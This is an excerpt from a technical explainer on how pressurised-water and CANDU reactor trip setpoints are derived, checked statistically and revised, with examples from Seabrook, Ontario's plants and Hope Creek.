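| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| ΔT₀ | ΔT at full power, measured in the plant during startup tests |
| K₁ | Setpoint under normal conditions, as a fraction of ΔT₀ |
| K₂ | Reduction for each degree that the average temperature is above normal |
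| T and T′ | Measured average temperature, and its normal value at full power |
| τ₁ and τ₂ | Time constants that compensate for delays in measuring the temperature |
| s | Mathematical symbol for a rate of change; the fraction equals 1 when the temperature is steady |
| K₃ | Increase for each psi that the pressure is above normal |
| P and P′ | Measured pressure, and its normal value |
| f(ΔI) | Reduction when too much of the power is in the top or bottom half of the core |

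K₂ has a minus sign because hotter water brings the rods closer to DNB, and K₃ has a plus sign because higher pressure makes DNB less likely.

The fitted surface is the analytical limit, and the analysts lower K₁ to allow for instrument errors. In one of Westinghouse's examples, the limit under normal conditions is 121.58 percent of full-power ΔT and the errors total 9.57 percent, which gives a setpoint of 112.01 percent. When ΔT comes within 3 percentage points of the setpoint, a signal automatically reduces the turbine's load, which may avoid the trip. *OPΔT and OTΔT Trip Setpoint Generation Methodology* (1984), a review in a Korean journal, describes the same sequence, in which the core limits come first, followed by settings that allow for errors in both the calculations and the measurements.

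### Lopsided power

Shifting power toward one end of the core changes the DNBR but not ΔT, which depends on the total power. Water heats up as it flows upward, so a rod that produces much of its power near the top gives off the most heat where the water is already hot.

The function f(ΔI) corrects for this. Westinghouse selected a group of "standard" lopsided power patterns from a large set of three-dimensional core calculations. These were the worst patterns it had found for different degrees of imbalance. For each pattern, the analysts use THINC to find the power at which the DNBR falls to 1.30 at two inlet temperatures, which correspond to 118 percent and 80 percent power.

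The permitted power, plotted against the imbalance, is flat in the middle and slopes down on both sides. In the flat part, called the deadband, the limits from the first step already protect the core, so f(ΔI) is zero. Outside the deadband, f(ΔI) grows in proportion to the excess imbalance, and the setpoint falls by the same amount.

The analysts map the limits on power, temperature and pressure once, for the reference power pattern, and then apply a single correction. This saves a great deal of calculation because they don't need a separate map for every possible pattern. But they have to show that the correction is large enough for patterns that occur in real upsets, which was the purpose of the later verification.

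### An example from Seabrook

NextEra Energy Seabrook's *Seabrook Reload Cycle 25 Core Operating Limit Report* (2026) lists the current constants for a plant in New Hampshire. K₁ is 1.210, K₂ is 0.021 per °F and K₃ is 0.0011 per psi. The normal average temperature is at most 589.1 °F, and the normal pressure is 2,235 psig. The deadband runs from −20 to +8 percent. Each percent outside the deadband lowers the setpoint by 2.87 percentage points if the excess power is in the bottom half of the core and by 1.71 if in the top half.

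Suppose the average temperature slowly rises by 5 °F from 589.1 °F, the pressure falls by 50 psi, and the top half of the core produces more power than the bottom half, by 12 percent of full power.

| Change | Effect on the setpoint | Setpoint, percent of full-power ΔT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal conditions | | 121.0 |
| Temperature 5 °F above normal | −0.021 × 5 = −10.5 points | 110.5 |
| Pressure 50 psi below normal | −0.0011 × 50 = −5.5 points | 105.0 |
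| ΔI 4 points outside the deadband | −0.0171 × 4 = −6.8 points | 98.2 |

A reactor at full power, where ΔT is 100 percent, would keep running with the first two changes but trip with all three. None of the three measurements would look alarming alone. The temperature would still be 1 °F below Seabrook's operating limit of 595.1 °F, and the pressure would be exactly at its limit of 2,185 psig.

The constants differ considerably between plants. In Westinghouse's example from the 1970s, K₁ is 1.120 and K₂ is 0.0095 per °F, less than half of Seabrook's value. But the trips occur at similar temperatures. At full power, with normal pressure and no imbalance, the plant in Westinghouse's example would trip after a slow temperature rise of 12.7 °F, and Seabrook after a rise of 10 °F.

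### Allowing for slow sensors

Heated water takes time to travel from the core to the temperature sensors, and the sensors take several more seconds to respond, so a trip based on the raw reading would come late. The fraction with τ₁ and τ₂ corrects for this by adding an amount that depends on how fast the temperature is changing.

At Seabrook, τ₁ must be at least 28 seconds and τ₂ at most 4. (NextEra Energy Seabrook numbers these constants differently.) If the temperature rises steadily by 0.1 °F per second, the corrected value settles 0.1 × (28 − 4) = 2.4 °F above the measured one. This lowers the setpoint by another 5 points.

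A larger τ₁ triggers the trip earlier but also amplifies electrical noise. With time constants of 28 and 4 seconds, a sudden jump in the signal is briefly multiplied by seven. Without a filter, a false jump of 0.5 °F would briefly lower the setpoint by more than 7 points. Westinghouse chose the time constants by simulating the whole plant. The trip had to be fast enough for the accident analyses without shutting down the reactor needlessly after a sudden loss of electrical load.

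### The overpower trip

The overpower delta-T trip protects the fuel pellets from melting. Its derivation runs in the opposite direction, in four steps:

1. The analysts choose a power limit, typically 118 percent.
2. They calculate how power could be distributed in the core during certain malfunctions, up to that limit.
3. They compare the highest local power with the power at which the centre of a pellet would reach its temperature limit.
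4. If the local power is too high, they either lower the 118 percent limit or reduce the setpoint when the power is lopsided. Westinghouse normally does the latter.

The limit on the calculated temperature is 4,700 °F (about 2,590 °C), far enough below the melting point to allow for errors in the calculation.

In the second step, the analysts simulate two kinds of malfunction with a simple model of the core. In one, control rods withdraw until the power reaches 118 percent. In the other, the amount of boron in the water changes by mistake while the rods move to keep the power constant. The model leaves out the feedback that would normally limit the power. For each case, the analysts calculate the local power at the hottest point and add 5 percent as a general allowance and 3 percent for manufacturing variations. They plot the results against the power imbalance between the top and bottom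 of the core, which produces a cloud of dots that engineers call a "flyspeck".

For 17-by-17 fuel assemblies, the temperature limit corresponds to about 23 kilowatts per foot of rod. Ellenberger and colleagues found that every case was considerably below this, whatever the imbalance. A rough calculation for their typical plant shows why. It produces 2,652 megawatts in 157 assemblies, each with 264 rods 12 feet long, so the average is about 5.3 kilowatts per foot. At 118 percent power the average is 6.3, and the hottest point would have to produce about 3.7 times as much to reach 23.

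These plants therefore need no correction for lopsided power in the overpower trip, and Seabrook has disabled that correction. Some older plants with smaller assemblies, whose limit is about 21 kilowatts per foot, have it. Westinghouse tightened their settings after finding that fuel pellets could shrink and leave gaps, a problem described in a later section. Plants later controlled the power distribution more strictly, which made the tighter settings more cautious than necessary, but Westinghouse left them in place.

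The setpoint equation for the overpower trip is also simpler, because it has no pressure term:

ΔT setpoint = ΔT₀ × {K₄ − K₅ × [τ₃s ÷ (1 + τ₃s)] × T − K₆ × (T − T′) − f(ΔI)}

K₄ is the setpoint under normal conditions. The K₅ term compensates for the delay in measuring temperature and acts only while the temperature is changing. K₆ corrects for changes in the water's density and heat capacity, which alter the ΔT that a given power produces. In Westinghouse's example, 118 percent power corresponds to a ΔT of only 115.6 percent at the normal average temperature. Subtracting 7.2 points for errors gives a setpoint of 108.4 percent.

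At Seabrook, K₄ is 1.116 and K₆ is 0.00175 per °F above the normal temperature. A steady average temperature 5 °F above normal lowers the overpower setpoint by 0.9 points and the overtemperature setpoint by 10.5. The responses differ because hotter water brings the rod surface much closer to DNB but has little effect on the temperature at the centre of a pellet.

### Testing the proxy against simulated upsets

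By 1977, Westinghouse had reason to recheck its standard power patterns. It had chosen them several years earlier, when plants operated under quite different rules, using core calculations that did not follow an upset over time. It therefore joined LOFTRAN, an existing program that calculates pressures, temperatures and flows in the whole plant, to TWINKLE, another that calculates how the power in the core changes over time. In two test events, the combined model gave almost the same results as the separate programs.

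The analysts had to find the worst states in which an upset could begin. The distribution of xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, was especially important because it changes slowly, so the distribution at the start of an upset persists and influences how the power pattern develops. The combined model took too much computation to run for every possible starting state.

They therefore began with a cheaper program called PANDA, which calculates fixed states of the core. They put each starting state through four simplified accidents:

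- The boron in the water became more dilute while the control rods stayed still.
- The water entering the core became colder.
- Control rods withdrew.
- The boron concentration changed while the rods moved automatically to hold full power.

The analysts stopped the calculation for a rod withdrawal, a cooldown or a dilution with stationary rods if power reached 118 percent. They plotted DNBR against ΔI for every case and used only the starting states with the lowest DNBR in the combined model.

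They then simulated five events in the typical three-loop plant:

| Event | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Control rods withdraw by mistake | Power and temperature rise quickly, and power shifts to the top of the core |
| Boron becomes dilute, with the rods under manual control | Power rises more slowly, but the pattern can become severely distorted |
| A turbine valve opens fully | The turbine draws more steam, which cools the reactor water and raises power |
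| Steam demand jumps by 10 percent | Similar to the turbine valve event, but possibly more severe |
| Boron changes, with the rods under automatic control | Total power stays constant while the moving rods distort the pattern |

Each event started with power 2 percent too high, the average temperature 6.5 °F too high and the pressure 30 psi too low. The analysts also varied the speed and strength of the control rods and the feedback from the water and fuel. They left out both delta-T trips so that DNBR could fall further during the events.

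To check the correction f(ΔI), the analysts took the power patterns from the simulated events and calculated how far the power would have to fall to keep the DNBR at 1.30. They compared this with the reduction based on the standard patterns at the same imbalance. The correction was adequate if the standard patterns always required at least as large a reduction.

NRC staff concluded that it was. Their evaluation, printed with Westinghouse's approved report, describes the corrections as conservative compared with the simulations. The staff considered the test comprehensive enough because it covered the limiting types of event and the whole fuel cycle. Westinghouse had also checked one important assumption, the relation between control rod position and the power of the hottest rod, for 50 rod positions in nearly 30 plants.

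Outsiders can read how Westinghouse did the test and that the NRC accepted the result, but the margin between the worst case and the limit is not public. Westinghouse removed the plotted comparison from the public version as a trade secret, and its manager of nuclear safety asked the NRC to keep the full version confidential (Rahe, 1986).

The test also compared one calculation with another. It is good evidence that a few standard patterns can replace a detailed simulation. But Westinghouse used THINC or equivalent programs to find the DNBR in both calculations, so an error in the DNB formula could affect both results in the same way and go unnoticed. The evidence for the formula has to come from the heated-rod experiments.

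### The NRC's conditions

The NRC accepted the method for plants that use constant axial offset control, in which operators keep the power imbalance between the top and bottom of the core within a narrow band. This also prevents large swings in xenon. Westinghouse considered the method valid for all its plants with these trips. The NRC staff agreed that later fuel designs, DNB formulas and operating schemes did not invalidate the basic approach, but they required Westinghouse to account for such changes. Whenever a change could affect the core's power distribution, someone must recheck that the standard patterns are adequate.

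Seabrook, for example, now operates under a more relaxed scheme that permits a wider band. The 1986 approval alone doesn't cover the relaxed scheme, which Westinghouse described in a separate report.

In this evaluation, the NRC staff considered only whether Westinghouse had properly applied the computer programs and methods for calculating DNBR and fuel temperature to the trip settings, and did not review the programs or methods themselves. The staff accepted the error allowances because Westinghouse had added the errors directly, which gave larger allowances than the statistical method it had since adopted. The NRC also warned that if its criteria changed, Westinghouse or the plants would have to revise the report or justify its continued use.

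### Where the proxy fails

The four measurements indicate the distance to DNB only under certain conditions. Other trips or operating limits must protect the core when those conditions do not hold.

| Condition | Why it matters | Protection if it does not hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coolant flow is at least the assumed value | The map of safe combinations assumes this flow | Trips on low flow and on loss of pump speed or power |
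| The hot leg does not boil | ΔT no longer follows power once water boils | The boiling limit built into the overtemperature trip |
| Pressure is within the mapped range | The analysts did not calculate limits outside it | High and low pressure trips |
| The upset is slow | The temperature sensors lag behind the core | High neutron flux trip |
| The power pattern is no worse than those analysed | ΔI compares only the two halves of the core | Operating limits on control rods and power distribution |

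If flow drops by 20 percent while power stays the same, ΔT rises by about 25 percent, so the overtemperature trip would eventually act. But it could act too late, because the hotter water first has to reach the sensors and warm them. A steady difference between real and assumed flow matters less for the power measurement, because plant staff measure ΔT₀ in the plant.

The power pattern is the hardest condition to check from outside the core. A sharp peak in the middle of the core can leave ΔI at zero, as can a single assembly that is much hotter than its neighbours. Total power and ΔT may also look normal, so the high flux and delta-T trips might not respond.

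Plants therefore restrict how far the control rods may be inserted and periodically measure the power distribution inside the core. At Seabrook, local power at the hottest point may not exceed 2.5 times the core average at full power, and the limit is stricter in the upper part of the core. Before comparing a measurement with this limit, staff add 3 percent for manufacturing tolerances, 5 percent for measurement error, and an allowance for changes during operation. If the result is too high, they can switch to a narrower permitted band for ΔI. If the margin is still too small, NextEra Energy Seabrook requires them to keep the reactor below 50 percent power.

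## How much margin does conservatism add, and can it be replaced?

In the analyses described so far, engineers mostly handle uncertainty by assuming the worst value of each quantity. A real plant hardly ever has all of those values at once, so a trip limit that passes the analysis usually leaves more margin than the result shows. Statistical methods can replace some of these assumptions, and plant owners have a strong interest in them because the extra margin may let a plant run at higher power.

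### What happens when worst cases are stacked

Suppose that five independent errors affect a result, and that each has a 5 percent chance of shifting it by more than 1 percent in the unsafe direction. An analyst who assumes a 1 percent unsafe shift from every error allows for 5 percent in total. If the errors follow normal distributions centred on zero, their total has a 95 percent chance of staying below √5 percent, or about 2.2 percent. It would exceed 5 percent about once in 8,500 cases.

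This reasoning depends on the five errors being independent. If they all had the same cause and always moved together, the total would exceed 5 percent once in 20 cases, and the full allowance would be justified.

Analysts then assume that a control rod sticks, a component fails and most ordinary control systems are unavailable. Each assumption makes the analysed case rarer, but the analysis does not show how rare. *Determination of Realistic Margins to Fuel Heatup for Slow Loss of Regulation* (Novog, Sermer and colleagues, 2008) concludes that bounding assumptions make it impossible to determine the exact margin to a safety limit. For example, if a calculated pressure peaks 20 psi below its limit, the real peak might be 50 or 250 psi below the limit.

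Stacking conservative assumptions can also change the order of events. In Westinghouse's analysis of a turbine trip, the reactor runs for about 8 seconds until the high-pressure trip releases the rods. In a real AP1000, the steam bypass and rapid power reduction might prevent any reactor trip. The pessimistic analysis tests the pressure limit well, but it would be a poor guide for training operators or deciding which equipment matters most.

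*Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a British nuclear industry guide from the Safety Case Forum, describes over-conservatism as relatively common. Symptoms of over-conservatism include a safety case that is larger and more complex than expected and costs too much to produce.

D'Auria (2010), in *IAEA SSG-2 Deterministic Safety Analysis for NPP*, attributes early analysts' use of conservative programs and inputs mostly to limited computer capacity, a lack of data and the difficulty of modelling complicated physics. Some conservative assumptions from that period remain in US regulations. Appendix K to Part 50, which sets out one of two ways to analyse a loss of coolant, requires analysts to assume 20 percent more decay heat than a 1971 standard predicts.

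### Moving the errors into the DNBR limit

Westinghouse uses a statistical method, the Revised Thermal Design Procedure, for AP1000 events that threaten DNB. Analysts start from nominal conditions and compensate by requiring a higher DNBR.

They estimate the possible errors in the operating conditions, the power distribution, the fuel's dimensions, the computer programs and the DNB formula, and work out how much each would change the DNBR. They then combine the random errors statistically and raise the DNBR limit until it satisfies the 95/95 criterion. The following example uses invented numbers:

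| Source of error | Possible reduction in DNBR |
| --- | --- |
| Scatter of the DNB formula | 12 percent |
| Reactor power | 8 percent |
| Coolant temperature | 6 percent |
| Coolant flow | 5 percent |
| Coolant pressure | 3 percent |

Adding the errors directly gives 34 percent, so the plant would need a nominal DNBR of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.34), or 1.52. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 16.7 percent, and a limit of 1.20.

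The real limits are similar to the second figure. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* gives a limit of 1.14 for the main DNB formula alone. Including the other errors raises it to 1.21 or 1.22 for most events that use the method, and to 1.25 for core and axial offset limits, the kind the overtemperature trip depends on. The other errors therefore add only about 6 to 10 percent.

Westinghouse subtracts the effect of any known instrument bias directly from the DNBR. It also deliberately performs the accident analyses to a higher DNBR limit than the statistics require. Part of this reserve covers bent fuel rods, which narrow the path for the water and reduce the DNBR by up to about 2 percent, and part is for penalties that Westinghouse did not anticipate.

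The method replaces only some of the stacked assumptions. Analysts still assume that the trip occurs at its analytical limit, that the most effective rod sticks and that a component fails. Where the method does not apply, Westinghouse uses the older Standard Thermal Design Procedure and adds the errors directly to the starting values.

### Why 59 runs are enough

Best-estimate-plus-uncertainty analysis extends this approach to the whole calculation. Analysts use a program that predicts the event as realistically as possible and assign each uncertain input a probability distribution. They run the program many times, each time with input values drawn at random from those distributions. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the prediction is.

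A single run can take hours, so analysts want to use the fewest runs that will support a 95/95 statement. They calculate that minimum using work that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941.

Take the peak cladding temperature after a large pipe break. Let T be the temperature that 95 percent of all possible runs would stay below. Nobody knows T, but any one random run has a 0.95 chance of staying below it. The chance that *n* independent runs all stay below it is 0.95ⁿ, and this must be no more than 5 percent:

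0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4

With 59 runs, the chance that all of them fall below T is 4.8 percent, so there is a 95.2 percent chance that the hottest run is at or above T. If that run stays below the limit of 2,200 °F, the analysts can say with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of possible outcomes would too.

The number of runs does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain or on how the results are distributed. It rises to 93 if analysts use the second hottest run instead of the hottest, and to 124 if they make one 95/95 statement covering three results together, such as cladding temperature, oxidation and hydrogen production.

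The highest of 59 results lies at about the 98th percentile on average, but another set of random draws could give a noticeably different temperature. An analyst who repeated all 59 runs three times and reported only the lowest of the three maximums would have about a 14 percent chance of reporting a temperature below T. Analysts therefore have to fix the number of runs in advance and accept the result.

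The rule also doesn't account for errors in the program, such as an important process that is missing from all 59 runs. The NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005) therefore requires developers to compare their programs' predictions with experiments on individual processes and on whole systems. They have to check all the important measured variables, because two errors can cancel each other and make one prediction look accurate. Plant records can only supplement these experiments, because plant instruments usually don't provide enough detail.

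### The CANDU overpower trip

Canadian engineers have gone further and used statistics to derive a trip setpoint itself. A typical CANDU, the Canadian type of reactor, has about 480 fuel channels. Operators refuel it while it is running, so the power of each channel keeps changing. The reactor has two independent shutdown systems. Each has a neutron overpower trip, which typically uses 40 to 50 detectors inside the core, divided into three groups. A group signals a trip when one of its detectors passes the setpoint, and the reactor shuts down when two groups signal a trip.

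This trip protects against a slow loss of regulation, in which the power control system fails and power rises fairly evenly across the core. It is meant to shut the reactor down before dryout, when liquid water stops wetting part of the fuel's surface. Dryout plays the same role in the analysis as DNB does in a pressurised water reactor.

With perfect knowledge, engineers could calculate the ideal setpoint for any moment:

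ideal setpoint = M × D

- M is the margin to dryout. For each channel, engineers divide the power at which it would dry out by its present power, and M is the lowest result.
- D is the detector reading that controls the trip. Engineers take the highest reading in each group, and D is the lowest of the three.

They use the lowest group because they assume that the first group to vote is out of service. The trip then has to wait for both of the others.

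Suppose the channel closest to dryout could produce 40 percent more power before reaching it, and the highest readings in the three groups are 90, 93 and 96 percent. When power has risen by 40 percent, the group with the lowest reading, which trips last, reads 90 × 1.4, or 126 percent. A setpoint above 126 percent would trip the reactor too late.

In practice, the calculations and detectors have errors, and the ideal setpoint changes as operators refuel the reactor. In *SIMBRASS and Neutron Overpower Analysis*, Levine, Blake and Attia describe the program that Ontario's nuclear plants had used for more than 20 years to deal with this. For each of many power patterns, including abnormal ones, the program draws random errors and finds the setpoint that gives a 98 percent chance of a trip before dryout. The plant has to use the lowest of these setpoints, so the method treats the errors statistically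 but still assumes the worst power pattern.

As a plant ages, wear in its cooling system reduces the margin to dryout, so the plant must either lower its trip setpoint or operate at lower power. Novog and colleagues warn that traditional methods may predict consequences that threaten full-power operation.

Ontario Power Generation and Bruce Power, which operate the plants, turned to a method based on extreme value statistics. It separates day-to-day variation in the core from engineers' imperfect knowledge of the core. The goal is 95 percent confidence that the trip comes early enough in 95 percent of slow loss-of-regulation events. The method can also assign a probability to each power pattern, so the least favourable one no longer has to determine the setpoint.

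The method also addresses the bias from picking the lowest of many estimates. Suppose all 480 channels could really produce 40 percent more power, and the calculated margin of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 percent. The lowest of the 480 estimates would typically be about 9 percent too low, at 1.27 instead of 1.40. An analyst who took this value and then subtracted an allowance for error would partly count the same error twice.

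But this argument also depends on the errors in the channels' estimates being independent. If a flaw in the model shifts all the estimates together, the lowest one does not have this bias, and correcting for it could make the setpoint too high.

### Is dryout too strict a criterion?

Novog and colleagues argue that preventing dryout is too conservative a goal for a CANDU. CANDU fuel gives off less heat per unit of surface than the fuel in a pressurised water reactor, so its metal sheath heats up only mildly after dryout. They also cite experiments in which fuel operated beyond dryout for long periods without unacceptable damage.

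The study measured the effect of the criterion by calculating the setpoint for the same event in two ways. It used three years of operating records from several CANDU units and simulated the errors for 1,000 randomly selected core states. The trip had to come before dryout in the first calculation and before the sheath reached 600 °C in the second, which was more realistic.

| Criterion | Setpoint that meets it at 95/95 |
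| --- | --- |
| No dryout | 120.2 percent of full power |
| Sheath stays below 600 °C | 144.3 percent of full power |

The difference of 24 percentage points is the margin that the dryout criterion alone adds. Both calculations ignore the delay before extra power reaches the coolant and an automatic power reduction that might act before the trip. The second also uses a pessimistic formula for cooling after dryout. The full margin to fuel failure is therefore probably larger.

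Novog and colleagues also examined the core state that needed the lowest setpoint, less than 118 percent, to prevent dryout. With the trip at 120.2 percent, they estimated that the chance of reaching 600 °C in this state was less than 0.01 percent. They got this figure by fitting a curve to simulated results, so it depends on how well the curve describes very rare outcomes. The study covers a generic plant with an average core configuration. Ontario Power Generation and Bruce Power supported the research.

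The Canadian regulator's guide already allows some dryout. The first trip should act before dryout, but the second, backup trip only has to keep the sheath at or below 600 °C and limit the time after dryout to less than 60 seconds. The time limit complicates the case for a much higher setpoint. If power rose by 0.1 percentage points per second, it would take four minutes to climb from 120 to 144 percent. The fuel could spend much of that time in dryout without exceeding 600 °C, so the operators would have to show that it can withstand that long in dryout as well as the temperature.

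### The regulator's response to the new method

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) hired an independent statistician to review the 2010 version of the method. O'Hagan (2013), in *OPG/BP 2010 EVS Methodology for Calculation of NOP Trip Setpoint*, found the theory mathematically correct and endorsed its basic approach. He then tested the method on simulated problems whose answers he knew.

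In the tests most like a real reactor, the method gave adequate protection except in some cases where the testers had accidentally used an unrealistic value. It did worse in the simpler tests. In one, with 100 samples and correct inputs, the calculated limit was unsafe in 14.2 percent of the simulated data sets, against a target of 5 percent. The unsafe limits left an average of 29.3 percent of cases unprotected, also against a target of 5 percent.

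O'Hagan also found that overestimating the errors in the physics programs could make the method less safe. In one simple test with overestimated errors, the limit was unsafe almost every time. This is probably because the method corrects for the bias in the lowest estimate, and assuming too much error makes that correction too large. An engineer used to traditional analysis would expect a larger error allowance to be safer.

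In most tests, the method set its limit lower than necessary, which hid many of its weaknesses. The developers had not fully explained this tendency, and it seemed to shrink as the number of samples grew, so O'Hagan did not think plants could rely on it. In one of the simplified problems, he compared the method with four versions of the traditional approach, which never gave an unsafe limit but set limits even further from the correct value.

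Choosing probabilities for the power patterns was another difficulty. O'Hagan asked what the 95 percent referred to. It could mean 95 percent of the events that will actually happen, 95 percent of events for every possible power pattern, or an average over the patterns. The first meaning requires engineers to know how often each pattern would be present during a loss of regulation, and they have very little evidence about that. *Compliance Strategy for Statistically Based Neutron Overpower Protection Safety Analysis Methodology* (Holliday, Phan and Nainer) confirms that the enhanced method weights the starting states by probability. A plant that relies on such weights has to check that its operation still matches them.

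O'Hagan identified three situations in which the method might not protect the fuel adequately. He concluded that any plant using it must provide assurance that it works in that application.

The operators revised the method, partly in response to O'Hagan's review. By 2021 they were using versions from 2016 and 2018 in updated analyses, according to the CNSC's *Advance Contract Award Notice* (2021). CNSC staff still wanted an independent check of some key concepts, including the assumption that errors in different channels are independent, and planned to hire him again. The CNSC has also worked on its own statistical model, which estimates how often the trip would fail to protect the fuel for a proposed setpoint and a given set of detectors. This lets the regulator check a setpoint without relying on the operators' method.

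### What regulators accept in 2026

The main international guidance is the IAEA's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, also known as SSG-2 (Rev. 1), which the International Atomic Energy Agency published in 2019. It covers four approaches:

| Approach | How it works |
| --- | --- |
| Conservative | Pessimistic program and pessimistic inputs |
| Combined | Realistic program with pessimistic inputs |
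| Best estimate with uncertainty | Realistic program, with calculated uncertainty in the result |
| Best estimate without uncertainty | Realistic program and inputs, with no calculated uncertainty |

A best-estimate analysis for licensing normally keeps conservative assumptions about which safety systems work. The statistics cover the physics and the state of the plant, while the single failure criterion still applies. *DS491*, a summary of the revision by the German safety organisation GRS, lists experience with the earlier edition and the Fukushima accident among the reasons for the revision.

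Under the NRC's 2005 review plan, a method must either include an estimate of its uncertainty or produce demonstrably conservative results. Since 1988, US plants have been able to analyze loss-of-coolant accidents either realistically, with an estimate of the uncertainty, or under the conservative rules of Appendix K.

Part 53, the NRC's new voluntary rules, makes more use of risk assessment, but the version the agency proposed in 2024 still required a conservative analysis of design-basis accidents that relied only on safety-related equipment. Risk assessment would therefore change which accidents analysts study more than the need for margin in each calculation. Part 53 does not alter the trip limits of existing plants.

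Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to revise its regulations and issue final rules by November 2026. The pending proposal on deviations from the General Design Criteria could affect accident analysis more directly than Part 53, because it could make it easier for an applicant to propose a different basis for its trips.

### Should plants spend the margin on higher power?

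In 2000, for example, the NRC changed Appendix K so that US plants with more accurate instruments could assume less than the traditional 2 percent error in measured power. A plant that can show an error of 0.4 percent can raise its power by about 1.6 percent without changing the maximum power assumed at the start of its accident analysis.

The argument for raising power this way is that the old allowance covered an error that the new instrument has reduced. The plant produces more electricity without exceeding the power already analysed. In an 800-megawatt unit, each percentage point adds 8 megawatts. Owners of ageing plants can also argue that pessimistic assumptions should not force them to reduce power when a better calculation shows enough margin.

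The argument against replacing conservatism with statistical methods is that these methods cover only the uncertainties analysts have identified. Excess conservatism may also protect against a mistake in the model or an undiscovered effect. A plant that uses the margin to run at higher power loses some of that protection, and the higher power also increases decay heat.

Operators also risk using the same margin more than once. Canadian operators have used the new versions of the overpower method to deal with ageing and to support core changes for producing isotopes. Each use may be acceptable alone, but someone has to check that the plant has enough margin for all of them together.

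The argument for higher power is stronger when the margin comes from a better instrument or new equipment, which staff can test in the plant, than when it comes from assigning probabilities to power patterns, for which engineers have little evidence. A plant could also keep its power the same and use the margin to raise its trip setpoint, which would reduce needless trips without increasing decay heat.

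Bruce Power is now trying to recover power at its two stations in Ontario by returning to the original limits for the reactors, their channels and their fuel bundles, according to the CNSC. In August 2025 the company asked for approval of a first step by July 31, 2026. It planned to start with Unit 6, which has been refurbished, so part of the margin may come from new equipment. CNSC staff (2026) recommended intermediate limits of 95.5 percent of full power at Bruce A and 96 percent at Bruce B, along with a regulatory hold point, which the company may not pass without the regulator's consent.

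## What happens when the analysis behind a limit proves wrong?

Some plants have run for years with a trip that did not match its analysis, or with an analysis that described the plant incorrectly. The causes in four American cases were fuel that behaved in a way nobody had expected, a calculation that predicted the wrong trip, an amplifier that engineers scaled incorrectly, and an old filter in the circuit that engineers overlooked when they moved some sensors. People found these errors by examining used fuel or rechecking calculations, not through an accident.

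### Fuel pellets that shrank

In 1972, inspectors at the Ginna plant in New York found fuel rods whose cladding had flattened in places. The uranium dioxide pellets inside had shrunk, although early designers had expected them to swell as fission products built up. Manufacturers make the pellets by pressing and baking powder, which leaves small pores. Radiation had closed many of the smallest pores, causing the shrinkage, which engineers call densification. As the pellets settled, gaps opened between them, and the coolant pressure pushed the cladding into the gaps.

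If a pellet's density rises from 92 to 96 percent of the density of solid uranium dioxide, each of its dimensions shrinks by about 1.4 percent. A 12-foot column of pellets becomes 2 inches shorter. The rod produces the same heat over a shorter length, so its linear heat rate rises by about 1.4 percent. A gap in the column also creates a local peak in power, because it contains no uranium to absorb neutrons, so more of them reach the fuel nearby. The pellets also become thinner, which widens the layer of gas around them and makes it harder for heat to escape.

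All of this makes the centre of a pellet hotter, and the overpower delta-T trip guards against that overheating. Suppose analysts had assumed an unbroken column of pellets and calculated 20.5 kilowatts per foot at the hottest point when the reactor was at 118 percent power, against a limit of about 21 in the older plants. A local peak of 5 percent would raise the 20.5 to 21.5, and the trip would have to act at about 115 percent power to keep the hottest point at 21.

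Westinghouse responded by making the trip's correction for lopsided power stricter and sometimes lowering the 118 percent value, according to the NRC evaluation printed with the report by Ellenberger and colleagues. Plants also had to restrict their use of part-length control rods, which absorb neutrons over only part of their length and can distort the power distribution. Manufacturers later made fuel pellets with more stable pores and filled the fuel rods with pressurised helium, which helps the cladding resist collapse.

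Once engineers knew about the gaps, they could use the same method to recalculate the trip with the extra local power included. But they could not have discovered the gaps through the method itself.

### A falling pressure and the wrong trip

The second case concerns boiling water reactors, where analysts use a formula to predict the power at which a fuel assembly loses effective cooling. At Hope Creek in New Jersey, the safety limit based on this formula applied only above 785 psig (about 54 bar), because General Electric had originally tested the formula only down to about that pressure. Below 785 psig, a simpler safety limit capped the reactor at 24 percent of rated power. PSEG Nuclear's *License Amendment Request* (2020) explains that this cap is cautious, because tests at low flow, from atmospheric pressure up to 800 psia, indicated that the core could produce more than 50 percent of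 rated power before an assembly lost effective cooling.

On March 29, 2005, General Electric reported that an upset could lower a reactor's pressure below 785 psig while its power was still above the cap. The report, SC05-03, appears in the NRC's *Part 21 Reports* (2005) under the title "Potential to Exceed Low Pressure Technical Specification Safety Limit".

In this upset, the steam pressure regulator fails and opens the valves to the turbine and the condenser. Steam rushes out, and the pressure in the reactor falls. The lower pressure makes more bubbles form in the water, so the water level rises. In General Electric's original calculations, the high water level tripped the turbine, which tripped the reactor.

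Better computer models showed that the level might not rise as far. In that case, the pressure would keep falling until the main steam isolation valves closed, which would trip the reactor. At some plants, the reactor pressure would fall below 785 psig before that happened.

Hope Creek's Chapter 15 already included the event, but analysts had calculated it with a model in which the wrong trip ended it.

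The effect on the fuel was less clear than the effect on the safety limit. PSEG Nuclear argues that the fuel was never in danger, because the power an assembly can safely produce increases as the pressure falls. But the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, argues in *The Race to Resolve the Boiling Water Reactor Safety Limit Problem* that the formula could not be relied on outside its approved range, so nobody could say whether the fuel would be damaged.

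In 2006 the industry asked the NRC to allow brief violations of the limit by changing only the explanatory text accompanying the technical specifications. The NRC refused in August 2007. UCS quotes the NRC staff's concern that, in some events near full power, heat stored in the fuel might cause some damage. PSEG Nuclear cites the same refusal as evidence that the NRC did not think the cladding was at risk.

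Plant owners could either raise the pressure at which the isolation valves close, so that the reactor would trip earlier, or justify a lower pressure for the safety limit. UCS lists 28 of 34 reactors that lowered the safety limit between 2014 and 2017, most of them to about 685 psig. The list does not cover valve settings, so some of these plants may have raised those as well.

PSEG Nuclear considered combining the two for Hope Creek, with a safety limit of 685 psig and a higher valve setting. In simulator runs, the higher setting made the valves more likely to close after an ordinary reactor trip. Closing them would cut the reactor off from the condenser, which normally removes its heat, and give the operators more to deal with. The company therefore kept the existing valve setting and asked for a safety limit of 585 psig, low enough for the calculated pressure to stay above it.

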